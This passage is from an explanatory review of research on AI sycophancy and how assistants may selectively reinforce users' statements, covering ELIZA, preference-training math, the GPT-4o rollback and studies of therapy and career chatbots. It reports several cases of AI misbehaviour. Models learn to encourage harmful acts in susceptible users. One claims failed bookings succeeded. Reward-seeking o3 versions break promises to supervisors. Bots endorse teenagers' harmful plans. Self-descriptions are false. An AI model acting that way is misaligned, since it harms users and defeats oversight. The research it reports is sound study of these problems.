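Jha and colleagues replaced the counselor's replies in each transcript but left the client's words unchanged, so the clients never heard the models. The study measured whether the models could respond as the method recommends, but it could not measure whether clients would then have voiced more change talk or drunk less.

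In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write out a counselor's private reasoning, including what the client seems to want and which strategy to use. A second model then wrote the reply. They rewarded the small model for reasoning that was coherent and matched reasoning reconstructed from real counseling sessions. When OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the replies, 94.7% were consistent with the method, compared with 84.3% when GPT-4o had only a basic description of the task. The number of reflections per question rose from 0.28 to 1.17.

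Yang and colleagues let the conversations develop freely, but GPT-4o also played the clients. Jha and colleagues had decided against simulated clients because earlier studies had found them too compliant and agreeable. A simulated client that talked itself into quitting would be weak evidence that a person would do the same.

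## How could an assistant come to favor some of its user's ideas?

Developers can instruct an AI counselor to favor change talk, but a program can also favor some of what its user says without being told to. ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, did so in the 1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian therapist by turning the user's words into questions and restatements. Weizenbaum (1966) explained that he chose a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the therapist has some purpose in asking.

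ELIZA had only a ranking of words. It scanned each message for keywords and built its reply around the highest-ranked one. If it reached a comma or period after finding a keyword, it discarded the rest of the message. In Weizenbaum's published script, "computer" has a rank of 50, "my" has a rank of 2, and "I" has no rank, which counts as 0.

Suppose the woman with the bakery plan types, "I found a shop on a good corner, though my savings may not last the winter." ELIZA finds the keyword "I," reaches the comma and discards the clause about her savings. Under the published rules, its first reply would be "You say you found a shop on a good corner." If she leaves out the comma, ELIZA scans the whole sentence, "my" outranks "I," and the reply is "Your savings may not last the winter." Both replies only return her own words, but which half she gets back depends on the comma. If her brother had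 lost his money on a computer shop instead of a restaurant, ELIZA would have answered that news with "Do computers worry you."

*Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) explains that ELIZA also stored statements containing "my" and returned to them when a later message matched none of its templates. ELIZA could therefore bring up the woman's savings again many turns later, but only if she had left out the comma.

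The script also gave friendlier replies to certainty than to doubt. It could answer "yes" with "I understand," while its replies to "perhaps" included "Why the uncertain tone" and "Can't you be more positive." Weizenbaum was probably just imitating a therapist's probing, but a user who sounded sure would have had a smoother conversation.

These rules are a good guide to how the program behaved. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) restored the original code, ran it with the 1966 script, and reproduced Weizenbaum's published conversation except in two places. ELIZA's rules changed only when someone edited the script, whereas today's assistants learn many of their habits from people's approval.

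### How raters' choices become a model's habits

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually put it through *preference training*, which adjusts it toward replies that people, or a model of people's judgments, score higher. A common version has four steps:

1. The model writes two or more replies to the same message.
2. A rater picks the better reply.
3. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give high scores to the kinds of reply that raters pick.
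4. They adjust the first model so that high-scoring replies become more likely, while limiting how far it can move from its starting point.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this process does when raters like agreement. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a form of preference training. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user beyond what the case warrants.) In the simplest case, the model has one affirming reply and one critical reply to each statement. Their analysis then gives

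new odds of affirming = old odds × (odds that raters prefer the affirming reply)^β

where β is the strength of the optimization in step 4.

Suppose an assistant initially affirms half of its users' plans and half of their doubts. Raters pick the affirming reply 60% of the time when it responds to a plan, but only 45% of the time when it responds to a doubt. This may be because "That corner sounds ideal" is more pleasant to read than "Yes, your money may run out."

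| Optimization strength (β) | Plans affirmed | Doubts affirmed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 45% | +0.15 |
| 2 | 69% | 40% | +0.29 |
| 4 | 84% | 31% | +0.53 |

At a strength of 1 the assistant copies the raters' preferences, and at higher strengths it exaggerates them. Here, a 15-point difference among the raters has become a 53-point difference in the assistant. Nobody intended this; the raters never had to compare a plan with a doubt, and each may have thought only about which of two replies was more helpful.

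If raters had preferred the affirming reply 60% of the time for both plans and doubts, the assistant would end up affirming 84% of each, and its selectivity would be zero. So raters' general preference for agreement does not by itself explain why an assistant would favor plans over doubts.

Equal preferences can still produce selectivity if the model starts out surer about some statements than others. Suppose it affirms a plainly false claim about interest rates only 2% of the time. The same training that makes it affirm plans 84% of the time, up from 50%, would make it affirm the false claim only 9% of the time. Approval therefore changes a model's replies most when it has no settled answer, as is probably true of most plans and hopes.

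### Do raters and reward models favor agreement unevenly?

Shapira and colleagues tested their analysis on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average than those that corrected. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the one they kept more likely to agree with the user on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less likely to agree on the others.

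This is good evidence that one training signal can raise agreement with some statements and lower it with others. The experiment used only factual questions, so it does not show that the favored statements are plans or hopes.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the replies were in three collections of human ratings. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

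| User's claim | HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | Community Alignment (raters in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Disputed, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Wrong, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The preference for agreement depended on the kind of claim and on who was rating. Chatbot Arena's voters favored agreement most when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, while the crowdworkers showed little preference in those cases. A model trained on the voters' choices should therefore favor different statements from one trained on the crowdworkers' choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these ratings, so this is a prediction.

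### The training loop and the conversation loop

Preference training slowly changes the model using the judgments of many people. The model's influence on a user is separate and happens within a conversation, while the model's training stays fixed. If an assistant responds to what the woman says about her shop and ignores what she says about her savings, she will probably say more about the shop, as clients in the recorded sessions did when therapists approached a topic. She then gives the assistant more plans to affirm.

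When raters judge replies one at a time, training does not reward the assistant for what the user says next, so any drift in the user's talk is a side effect. When developers collect approval from users instead, the assistant's effect on users also influences its training. A reply affects how the user feels, the user clicks a thumbs-up, and the click helps train the next version. Kopplin's "mutual elicitation" in therapy was a similar loop.

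OpenAI added a signal of this kind when it trained an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. It released the update in late April 2025 and began removing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The new signal was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also changed the model's use of memory and added newer data, and it believed that all these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

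The warning signs before release were weak. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy, but its release checks didn't test for it, and the company went ahead because users had responded well. Users' approval was a poor way to detect the problem if it had also helped cause it.

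OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not mention retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal mattered. The case is also better evidence of sycophancy than of selective reinforcement. A model that validates people's doubts as well as their impulses may be affirming nearly everything, and OpenAI did not report how often the model affirmed each kind of statement.

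### Learning which users to encourage

An experiment can isolate the effect of user feedback, which OpenAI's account could not. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on ratings from users played by other language models. Their main model was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training. After each round of conversations, they trained the model toward its best-rated replies and away from its worst-rated ones.

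In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In a second version, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement and the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and continued to advise everyone else appropriately.

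The chatbot told susceptible users apart from the others by short descriptions of each user, which made the susceptible ones sound gullible or dependent on it. The result held even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible. Any consistent difference between the groups may be enough for the chatbot to tell them apart.

The model selected between people rather than between kinds of statement, which is especially hard to detect. If a model encourages only the susceptible 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will find about two bad ones. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on standard sycophancy tests as it had before training.

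In another setting, training rewarded the model for changing what users did. Users asked whether they should try something risky, decided, and then continued the conversation. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic, but it shows how training can come to reward influence over the user.

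The researchers tried to fix these problems, with mixed results. In a task about booking tickets, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to screen harmful conversations out of the training data, the lies stopped, but the first model began discouraging users from booking at all.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the model produces its replies, so asking an assistant why it encouraged someone could be as unreliable as asking therapists to rate their own empathy.

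These results all came from simulated users, in settings that the researchers chose because they expected problems. They show that user feedback can teach a model to treat susceptible people differently. It is still unknown whether feedback from real users has done this to a commercial assistant.

### Side effects of training a better counselor

Selection can also appear when developers try to correct a different fault. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) trained three small models to respond to sustain talk as a motivational interviewer would. In the main experiment, each training example paired a good reply with one that confronted the client by arguing or lecturing. They wanted to know whether penalizing confrontation would make the models better counselors or just more accommodating.

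They compared each trained model with its original version on 142 new client statements. A separate language model judged which reply did more to keep the goal of change in view and which showed more respect for the client's position. The trained version of Qwen3-8B won 61% of the comparisons on respect but 40% on keeping the goal in view. The other two trained models also did worse than their originals on keeping the goal in view, winning 38% and 39% of the comparisons.

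One client in the test drank five or six beers over an evening and pointed out that this was not the same as drinking them in a row. The original model replied that it could still be binge drinking. The trained model said "That's a good point" and agreed that the total mattered less than the way the client drank. It affirmed the client's argument for continuing to drink, although the training had penalized only confrontation. Many of the confrontational replies had also kept the conversation on change, so penalizing them discouraged talk of change as well as confrontation.

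When the researchers let the model move further from its starting point, its win rate on the goal fell to 26%. This fits the numerical example, where stronger optimization magnified a side effect that was small at first.

The judge's ratings of whether replies kept the goal in view are less reliable than its ratings of respect. Three people with counseling training scored some of the same replies and often disagreed about which ones kept the goal in view, though their majority agreed with the judge on 76% of the comparisons with a clear winner. Chen and colleagues also tested only replies to sustain talk, meaning arguments against change. The models became more accommodating toward these arguments, but we don't know whether they became equally accommodating toward arguments for change.

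### Following the grader

The models in these experiments learned to favor particular kinds of reply. A model might instead learn, more generally, to produce whatever it predicts its grader will reward. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output during training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, a grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and was given a coding task it could finish only by breaking that promise.

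| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. In further tests of coding style, later versions also favored the grader's preferences over users' more strongly than the early version did.

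An assistant like this would favor whichever kind of statement it associated with high scores, whether plans or doubts, and its preference could change if its picture of the grader changed. This account is only plausible for ordinary chat, because Højmark and colleagues tested coding tasks. They note that a model might think about graders in such tasks but rely on simpler habits of pleasing users in conversation.

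### Written instructions and business aims

Besides preference training, selection could also come from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company can place in front of everything the user types. Chen and colleagues changed the manner of an unmodified Qwen3-8B with a prompt telling it to accept clients' objections without arguing while keeping change in view. The judge preferred its replies on respect 81% of the time, with no significant loss on the goal. OpenAI also reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy by changing its system prompt on a Sunday night, a day before it began the full withdrawal.

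A prompt can change how readily a model goes along with its user, so an operator (a company that builds a product on someone else's model) could use one to serve its own interests. For example, a seller of bakery ovens could tell its assistant to take up customers' plans and not dwell on their worries about money. Each reply might still accurately restate what the customer said. Williams and colleagues argue that companies have a commercial reason to train for user satisfaction and engagement. Commercial selection is therefore plausible and technically easy, but these experiments did not test whether companies do it.

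The instructions that developers write for grader models can also reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views." The researchers then trained two copies of a small Llama model for each of 20 values, one on the rules for that value and one on rules for its opposite.

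For all 20 values, the model trained toward the value was more likely to agree with claims it should have challenged. The average difference was only 3 percentage points, but it grew throughout training. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased this agreement and others reduced it. The experiment demonstrated the mechanism in one small model, and its importance in large commercial assistants is unknown.

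### What the assistant remembers about the user

Many assistants store information about a user and add it to later conversations. To test the effect of this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, each making a claim that called for some challenge or qualification, and sent them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the person before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect came from the match between the profile and the person.

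Past conversation had a smaller effect. A long exchange about personal matters raised agreement by about 2 points, even when it came from a different person, while one about mathematics and science slightly lowered it. Putting a long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the profile's effect.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that memory profiles often increased agreement, but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it was poor at building profiles. The study suggests that models often personalize their replies by mirroring the user's views. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

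These studies show that personal information can make a model more agreeable. They do not test whether it makes the model favor one side of a user's mixed feelings, but that is easy to imagine. If the woman's profile records that she dreams of opening a bakery but omits her brother's failed restaurant, the assistant will know only about the dream when she next expresses doubt.

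## Do today's assistants respond selectively?

Training, instructions and memory could each lead an assistant to respond more favorably to some of a user's statements than to others. Most tests of sycophancy can't show whether this happens, because they measure how much an assistant affirms, not whether that depends on what the user says. For example, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. An assistant could reach that figure by affirming everything a little too often, or by affirming plans constantly and doubts hardly ever. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to classify the user's statements as well as the assistant's replies.

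### Praise in half of all turns

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) examined this in a randomized trial of career reflection. Over four days, young adults chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, planned three steps and imagined their future. Some did this by talking with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while others answered nearly the same questions in a written survey. The trial ran twice in 2025, first with students and then with a larger national sample. In the larger run, agent users ended slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful about them than survey users. To find out why, Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 turns from the 185 people who had talked with the agent.

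Nepal and colleagues coded each of the agent's turns for nine moves, including open questions, restatement, validation (praise, approval or reassurance), challenge, and demands for a decision. They classed each participant's turn as exploring options, committing to one, describing a barrier, revising an earlier position or giving a minimal answer, and rated how certain the participant sounded. Two people tested the scheme on 200 turns. After checking language models against these two coders, Nepal and colleagues used the models to code the rest.

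In the second run, the agent had instructions not to be "overly agreeable" and to ask "gently challenging" questions. It praised participants in 52% of its turns and challenged them in 1.2%. Some of the praise was only an opener such as "Great," but about a third of all turns contained something more substantial. More than half of the participants finished all four days without being challenged. In the first run, when the instructions did not ask for challenges, the agent challenged participants in 1.1% of its turns. The two human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, so the challenge rates are approximate, but both found very few.

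Nepal and colleagues then compared how often the agent praised different kinds of statements. It praised participants between 48% and 57% of the time when they explored options, described a hard day, revised a plan or typed a few words, and 67% of the time when they committed to something. Its selectivity between commitments and other statements was therefore between +0.10 and +0.19, compared with +0.50 for the selective listener in the earlier example. Participants who sounded unsure received slightly more praise than those who sounded confident.

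Nepal and colleagues call this "indiscriminate affirmation," which is nearly right. Commitments did get extra praise, which favored what the program was meant to produce, but over the typical participant's 50 or so turns, that would have amounted to only a few more compliments.

Praise is only one way to respond selectively, however. The agent also restated or interpreted what people said in 84% of its turns, and the coding scheme did not record what those restatements kept or dropped. This audit would not have detected the steering in the bakery example, where the counselor used only restatements.

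### Asking again until people decided

The agent was much less neutral about which answers it accepted. Each day's script required a firm choice, such as a single career goal or a plan with three steps. In the second run, the agent demanded about ten decisions from each participant. It also praised the participant in 45% of these demands, which could make one option sound like the right answer.

About 15% of replies to these demands were not decisions. One participant, asked to choose between seeking advice and applying widely for jobs, wanted to do both. The agent agreed that combining them made sense, then asked which the participant would realistically try first. The participant guessed they would ask for advice first, perhaps the following week.

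The agent moved on after a decision, but after a hesitation it almost always asked the same question again in this way. So although its praise was nearly uniform, it was highly selective in how it responded to decisions and hesitations. Just over half of the hesitations ended in a commitment after the second demand, but these were the weakest commitments in the study. Their wording averaged 3.8 out of 5 for certainty, about half a point below the others.

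### Was the praise or the pressure linked to how people fared?

Praise was not linked to any outcome. The agent praised some participants in 24% of its turns and others in 73%, but the amount of praise did not predict how they felt that evening, at the end of the program or a month later. In the raw figures, people who got more praise had more doubts about their careers, but they had also been more doubtful before they started. Every participant received some praise, so these comparisons can't show what would have happened without it.

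Participants who received more demands for a decision ended the program with more doubt about their career plans, even after Nepal and colleagues controlled for initial doubt, age and gender. Each additional standard deviation in demands was associated with a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt. This was the only one of 32 such tests that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

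This link is observational. The trial randomly assigned people to the agent or the survey, but it did not randomize how often the agent demanded a decision. Participants influenced that, because the agent asked again when they didn't choose. An indecisive person would receive more demands and might end up more doubtful even without them. Adjusting for initial doubt helps, but it can't account for indecision that the first measure missed or that arose during the program.

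Other results are mixed. If repeated asking does the harm, the number of repeated demands should predict doubt especially well, but that link was only half as strong and not significant. This is a weak test, because there were few repeats per person. In the smaller first run, the link between all demands and doubt was also weak and not significant. But survey users were asked for the same decisions only once, and they ended with less doubt, as they would if the pressure mattered.

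Participants usually sounded slightly more certain at the end of a session than at the start, but the agent group finished the program with more doubt than the survey group. Someone who read only the transcripts would have thought the agent was helping people make up their minds.

### Siding with whoever is asking

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would side with both parties to the same dispute. They began with 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, readers had judged that the poster was not in the wrong. The researchers then used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other person's point of view. On average, the 11 models told both people that they were not in the wrong in 48% of disputes.

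| Model | Cleared both people | Validated both people | Accepted both people's framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 47% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 69% | 74% |
| Average of all 11 | 48% | 60% | 76% |

For the first column of figures, the models could only answer whether the poster was in the wrong. For the other two, they replied freely, and a language model scored the replies. GPT-5 cleared both people fairly rarely when it had to give a verdict, but in free replies it accepted both accounts of the problem in 81% of disputes. People asking for advice seldom insist on a verdict, so the free replies are probably closer to what most users see.

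These results are mainly evidence of uniform affirmation. A model that tells both people in a dispute that they were not at fault gives neither a reason to change position. It is selective only in that it favors the user over the person who is absent. If the woman with the bakery plan quarreled with her brother about money, the same assistant could assure each of them that they had behaved well.

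Some models did respond differently depending on how the user had behaved. Cheng and colleagues also compared models' replies with people's replies to general requests for advice and to posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models validated users' feelings 50 percentage points more often than people did in each set. But Gemini 1.5 Flash validated users 52 points more often than people did on general advice, and no more often than people when the user was in the wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, the gap grew from 29 points on general advice to 71 points when the user was in the wrong.

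### Newer models and consumer apps

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the two-sided test on newer models in spring 2026. They tested each model both through its API, which developers use to connect it to their own software, and through the website ordinary users see. Nearly all research on sycophancy has used APIs.

| Model | Cleared both people through the API | Cleared both people on the consumer site |
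|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The API figures show no general improvement over the older models from the same companies. Gemini did slightly better than before, Claude somewhat worse and OpenAI's model about the same, while DeepSeek rose from 65% to 82%. The comparison is rough because the models were not direct successors and Klem and Peters used a sample of the disputes.

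Three of the four models cleared both people about twice as often on the consumer site as through the API. Companies often add instructions, memory and other features to these sites, and Klem and Peters could not tell which of them mattered. DeepSeek's model cleared both people less often on the site. Klem and Peters suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony may partly explain this, but DeepSeek runs both the site and the API, so culture alone can't explain the gap between them.

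The API result for DeepSeek also limits how selective that model could have been. If it cleared both people in 82% of disputes, it cleared the person in the wrong at least 82% of the time. Even if it always cleared the person in the right, its selectivity could not exceed +0.18. Low rates of clearing both people are harder to interpret, since a model that blamed everybody would have a rate of zero.

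The two-sided test probably overstates the problem somewhat. In one pair that Klem and Peters quote, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother describes a much-needed night out with coworkers. A sensible friend might tell both of them that they did nothing wrong.

Klem and Peters also found reason to doubt the scoring of free replies. They used the same scoring model as Cheng and colleagues, who had found that its scores agreed well with those of human coders. In Klem and Peters's check, the agreement was weak. The model scored 53% of replies as accepting the user's framing, while their two human coders scored 31% and 36% that way. The high framing figures in the first table may therefore be inflated. The verdicts do not have this problem because they needed no interpretation.

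### Which wishes get support

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its own assistant, offers better evidence that support depends on what the user wants. Claude models labeled 308,210 conversations that people had with Claude in one week of February 2025, recording the values that each side expressed, such as "authenticity" or "efficiency," and how Claude responded to the user's values. When there were user values to respond to, Claude supported them about 66% of the time, acknowledged them neutrally 15% of the time, reframed them 10% of the time, and resisted them 8% of the time. Reframing meant accepting the user's concern but redirecting it toward another perspective.

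| Claude's response | Values that users were especially likely to express | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | Community building, empowerment | Writing personal or expressive content |
| Reframing | Self-improvement, honesty, physical attractiveness | Mental health and relationships |
| Strong resistance | Rule-breaking, moral nihilism | Attempts to obtain harmful content |

Claude was clearly selective here, and most people would want it to treat a community garden differently from a hacking attempt. Reframing is closer to the old worry about Rogers. When Claude reframed, it often answered with emotional validation, so a user who says she wants to improve herself may get a reply about being kind to herself, which changes the subject without contradicting her.

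The study does not show selective reinforcement, because Huang and colleagues did not track whether users expressed the supported values more often afterward. They compared different people with different requests, so they did not test whether Claude, like the bakery counselor, favors one side of a single person's mixed feelings. Claude may also have been inclined to see its own replies as helpful, although human reviewers nearly always agreed with the values it identified.

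Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, found that chatbots' responses differed greatly from plan to plan, even though a good therapist would oppose all of the plans. Clark posed as three troubled teenagers with ten chatbots that offered therapy or companionship. Each teenager asked the bots to support two harmful or unwise plans, and Clark pressed them to take a clear position.

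| The teenager's plan | Bots that endorsed it (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact | 9 |
| Drop out of high school | 4 |
| Join her AI friends "in eternity" | 3 |
| Date a 24-year-old teacher | 3 |
| Take a knife to school | 1 |
| Try cocaine | 0 |

Clark reports 19 endorsements out of 60, although the figures for the separate plans add up to 20. With either count, the bots' endorsements depended on the plan. They seem to have recognized drugs and weapons as dangerous but not a depressed girl's plan to cut herself off from people. The nine bots that approved of her plan used words like "mature" and "bold," and some offered to draft letters to persuade her parents.

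The advice the bots left out also depended on the topic. All ten suggested that a 14-year-old boy seek help from an adult when enemies at school threatened him, but six did not when a teacher ten years older asked him out.

A teenager who brought several of these ideas to one bot might learn which kind gets approval. Clark did not test this, and tried each plan only once with each bot. Clark also praised the bots for being supportive, which may have made them more likely to agree. The three that endorsed "eternity" may not have detected that the girl meant suicide.

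### Questions, encouragement and missing objections

An assistant can also favor a statement by asking about it, giving reasons for it or not mentioning the case against it. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) compared models' curiosity-driven questions with others asked at similar points in a conversation. Users wrote richer replies after the curious questions, though the size of the difference varied between datasets. This looks like the elicitation found in therapy recordings. It would become selective if an assistant asked curious questions about plans but not about doubts. The study did not examine whether assistants do this.

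In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in simulated conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They varied the simulated user's responses across 15 styles, such as arguing, venting, correcting the model or telling an anecdote. Nearly every model turn contained at least one technique, but the broad definition included giving a reason or offering encouragement.

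The mix of techniques barely changed with the user's style, though venting drew somewhat more encouragement. It changed much more with the topic. The models encouraged users in 53% of turns about mental health, compared with 20% overall. But the 15 styles describe how a person talks, not what they favor. An assistant could treat all 15 alike and still encourage a user's plans to open a bakery more than their doubts about it.

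Cheng and colleagues came closer to measuring missing objections. They gave models 3,777 statements that rested on shaky assumptions, such as someone's belief that their partner doesn't care about them. The models failed to challenge the assumption 86% of the time, and GPT-5 95% of the time. The scoring model that Klem and Peters found unreliable produced these figures too. Some assumptions were gloomy and others flattering, and the results do not show whether models challenged one kind more often. If the models accept both kinds equally, they may reinforce whatever mood the user is already in without favoring hope or despair.

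### What changes in a long conversation?

Selective reinforcement happens over time, so examining single replies can miss it. Early in the career agent's sessions, 82% of its replies stayed within a two-sentence limit, but after the fifteenth turn only 62% did. Several of Clark's bots objected to a plan at first and endorsed it when pressed, and one replied that it would support the teenager "no matter what."

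Klem and Peters describe an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested OpenAI's models over 20 turns with simulated users in risky or exploratory situations. GPT-5 flattered these users less than half as intensely as GPT-4o did through the API, and GPT-5's flattery was almost the same in the API and ChatGPT. This suggests that OpenAI reduced overt praise between the two models. It does not show whether the remaining praise depended on what the user said.

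A user could also pick up a chatbot's habits. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), pairs of models debated controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, it drifted toward a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, each tended to move toward the other's style, but not equally. For example, other models picked up Claude Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

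Ko and Geiping also describe a case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive remarks, so that small biases built up. If so, this would be an extreme form of the mutual influence that Kopplin saw between therapists and clients. A person may be much less likely than a copy of the same model to escalate in this way, since people get bored, disagree and end conversations.

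Evidence from real users is suggestive but hard to interpret. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) measured how long conversations continued after different kinds of messages. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, they continued for more than twice as long on average. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot said something had grand significance or misrepresented itself as sentient. Such replies may keep people talking, but someone already absorbed in a grand idea is also more likely both to prompt them and to stay. The analysis can't separate these explanations.

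### Can assistants describe their own influence?

If a user asks an assistant whether it is steering her, its answer might be wrong because it may describe its behavior from its instructions. If the career agent had done this, it would have said that it did not validate people automatically and that it gently challenged them. Both statements would have been false, according to the transcripts.

Assistants may also be least open about their values when they encourage users. Huang and colleagues found that Claude stated its values more openly when it resisted or reframed what a user wanted, and usually left them implicit when it supported the user.

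Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, compared an assistant's self-description with records of what its software had done. They built a companion called Lita that remembered facts about its users, kept a model of each user's habits and wrote notes about how it was changing. Nine of their colleagues used Lita for about a month, then read a self-portrait based on its notes and rated whether the portrait matched their experience of Lita.

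The records showed that two of Lita's three memory systems had never worked as designed. They were supposed to combine new observations with old ones, but the software compared entries by splitting them at spaces, and the Japanese entries contained no spaces. Lita therefore had no working mechanism for conversations to change it, although it claimed that they did.

Only one of the nine users agreed with that claim, so most were not fooled. They were less able to judge how well Lita was learning about them. On average they gave it a middling rating for understanding their interests, although it had discarded 74% of its observations about users' habits. Ikeda and Ishikawa argue that users can check claims about behavior they see, but not about processes hidden in the software. The study had only nine users and one faulty program, so it illustrates this argument but does little to prove it.

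The user sees every reply, so she can partly detect selectivity, but she would have to keep count of which of her statements the assistant passed over. The assistant may be no better at this. Its written reasoning is a doubtful guide, since Williams and colleagues found that their chatbot justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. None of these audits made the direct check of asking an assistant how often it had taken up the user's plans and how often her doubts, then comparing its answer with the transcript.

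## What do affirming assistants do to their users?

An assistant could praise half of what people say and still leave them unchanged, so to find out what affirmation does, researchers have to give some people an affirming assistant and others a different one. Several teams have done this, with thousands of participants. They mostly compared assistants that affirm a lot with assistants that don't, so they tested uniform affirmation more than selective reinforcement.

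### One affirming exchange

Myra Cheng, who also led the two-sided test of disputes, reported some of the largest effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. Her team found a 49% gap, seemingly in percentage points, between how often 11 models and people affirmed users' actions. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time and the models averaged about 87%, a difference of 48 points. The models also affirmed 51% of Reddit posters whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, and 47% of harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

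These rates cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave such replies to 885 of the 3,027 general requests. An assistant that rarely takes sides, but usually takes the user's side when it does, would therefore get a high score. The models also differed widely. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, Gemini affirmed 18% of the posters who were in the wrong and Qwen affirmed 79%.

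Cheng's team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes in which Reddit readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They then read one reply that either endorsed or criticized their imagined actions. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an affirming or a critical model. For example, when someone described not inviting a sibling, the affirming model defended the decision, while the critical one called it unjustified and brought up the sibling's point of view.

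The table shows how the affirmed participants differed from the criticized ones on seven-point scales.

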